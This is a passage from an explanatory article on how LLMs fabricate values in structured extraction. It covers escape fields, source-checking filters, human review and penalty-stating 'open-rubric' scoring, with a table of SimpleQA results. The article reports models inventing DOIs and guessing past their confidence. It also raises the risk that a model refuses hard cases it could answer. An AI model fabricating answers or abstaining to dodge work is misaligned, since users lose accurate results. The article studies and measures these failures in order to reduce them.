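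The new form has drawbacks. Its output is longer, and its eight nullable fields use half of the 16 that Anthropic allows. More complex grammars may also cause failures, as happened when providers rejected the résumé schema in Ferguson and colleagues' test.

### Why a blank may stay unused

An escape value allows a model to abstain but doesn't make abstention likely. Adding "not stated" to the sentiment list helps a model that gives it a probability of 0.70, as in the earlier example, but a model that gives it 0.02 would still fabricate 98% of the time. Most of the small open models in Usman's test behaved this way, perhaps because they failed to detect that the evidence was missing or because their training favored following the format.

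The "status" field lets a model refuse in a form that software can read, unlike Claude Haiku's refusals in prose. When the status is "wrong_document", the clinic's software can stop retrying, pass the file to a person and record the reason. A model can also use the refusal option to avoid difficult cases that it could answer, so the clinic should count how often it refuses wrongly.

To test for both problems, the clinic could take trial reports that state a DOI, make a copy of each with every trace of the DOI removed, and run both sets with the model, instructions and decoding settings it normally uses. Any DOI on the form for an altered copy is a fabrication. Blank DOI fields on the forms for the originals show how often the model abstains unnecessarily. The sentiment field needs its own test, since a model that doesn't fabricate in one kind of field may do so in another.

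Small tests can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model invents no DOI in 40 altered reports, its true fabrication rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 reports without a fabrication.

### Checking extracted values against the source

Developers of large extraction systems often filter out unsupported values after the model has produced them. The effect on the final record is similar to having the model abstain more often, though the filter doesn't change the model's behaviour. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to summarise about 330,000 Italian tax court judgments in a fixed format. They warn that an overly restrictive schema can force a model to supply elements that aren't in the text.

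The filter searches the original judgment for each law or case that the model cites. It tries the exact wording first, then a standard legal identifier, and then the cited document's number with the year within 100 characters of it. It deletes references that fail all three checks. The last check is the weakest, since it could accept a reference to a decree when the judgment cites a law with the same number and year.

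Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, apply a similar filter to measurements of solar cells. Their software searches the original paper for every extracted number and removes those it can't find. To allow for different ways of writing a number, it accepts an extracted efficiency of 21.3% if the paper contains "21%". An invented decimal place can therefore survive this filter, but coarsening would remove it.

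A number can also appear in the paper but belong to a different solar cell. Shabih and colleagues catch some of these errors by calculating each cell's efficiency from its current, voltage and a third measured quantity called the fill factor. They discard entries whose stated efficiency differs from the calculated one by more than 0.2 percentage points.

These two systems show how filters work in practice, but they don't isolate the effect of changing a schema. Before filtering, Shabih and colleagues found that more than 90% of the values Claude Sonnet 4 extracted were correct. After filtering, 99.6% of the automatically extracted entries passed the physics check, compared with 82.2% of older entries that people had compiled. That gap is weak evidence about fabrication, because the software had already removed the automatic entries that failed. Usman's comparison of forms with and without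 escape values is still more direct evidence of how changing a schema affects fabrication.

Human review is the slowest check. Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, extracted results from 1,124 documents about cold spraying, a method of building up metal parts from powder. Extraction took 91 minutes per document by hand and 2.4 minutes with a language model. Doing everything by hand would have taken about 1,704 hours, so they sent people only the extractions with a high risk of error. The final dataset includes hand-labeled results from 243 documents, which would take about 370 hours at the average speed. This approach saves a lot of time, but it misses confident errors that the risk check doesn't flag.

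### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

Changing how developers score models could reduce a model's tendency to guess, which forms and filters only work around. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, in which each question includes its scoring rule. The rule might deduct 3 points for an error, which sets the 75% threshold described earlier, or give 75% credit for abstaining, which has the same effect.

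They tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first; otherwise it abstains. The researchers applied this consistency check to four 2025 models on SimpleQA. In the table, each arrow points from the result without the check to the result with it, and the net score subtracts one point for each error.

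| Model | Right, scoring not stated | Wrong, scoring not stated | Net score, not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

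The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty without the check also helped, raising GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, the method raised accuracy by one or two points. This was partly because the researchers had designed that condition to replace the consistency check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers, so the model no longer abstained. Under open rubrics, a developer can therefore use a method that adapts to the stated score without losing accuracy. The experiment didn't retrain any models, so it shows which methods a scoring rule would favour, but not how much fabrication would fall if the whole industry adopted that rule.

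One objection is that models misjudge their own confidence, and the results support it. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the prompt told it to abstain when it was less than 75% confident. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

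Answering twice only partly solves this problem. It roughly triples the number of model calls and can't detect a false answer that the model repeats, as often happened with the confident errors Huang and colleagues studied.

Users may also prefer a model that answers. A blank on the clinic's form is an immediate nuisance, whereas a false DOI causes trouble only when someone follows it, so a clinician comparing two products might choose the one that fills every field. Some evaluations have this preference built in. Kalai and colleagues point out that WildBench, which grades answers to real users' requests, assigns 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

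Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A developer can do this for them by having the clinic's software add the scoring rule to every request. The software can also set a different penalty for errors in each field. The penalty can be high for the DOI, because a wrong DOI is useless, and lower for the year, because a near miss may still help the clinician find the trial.
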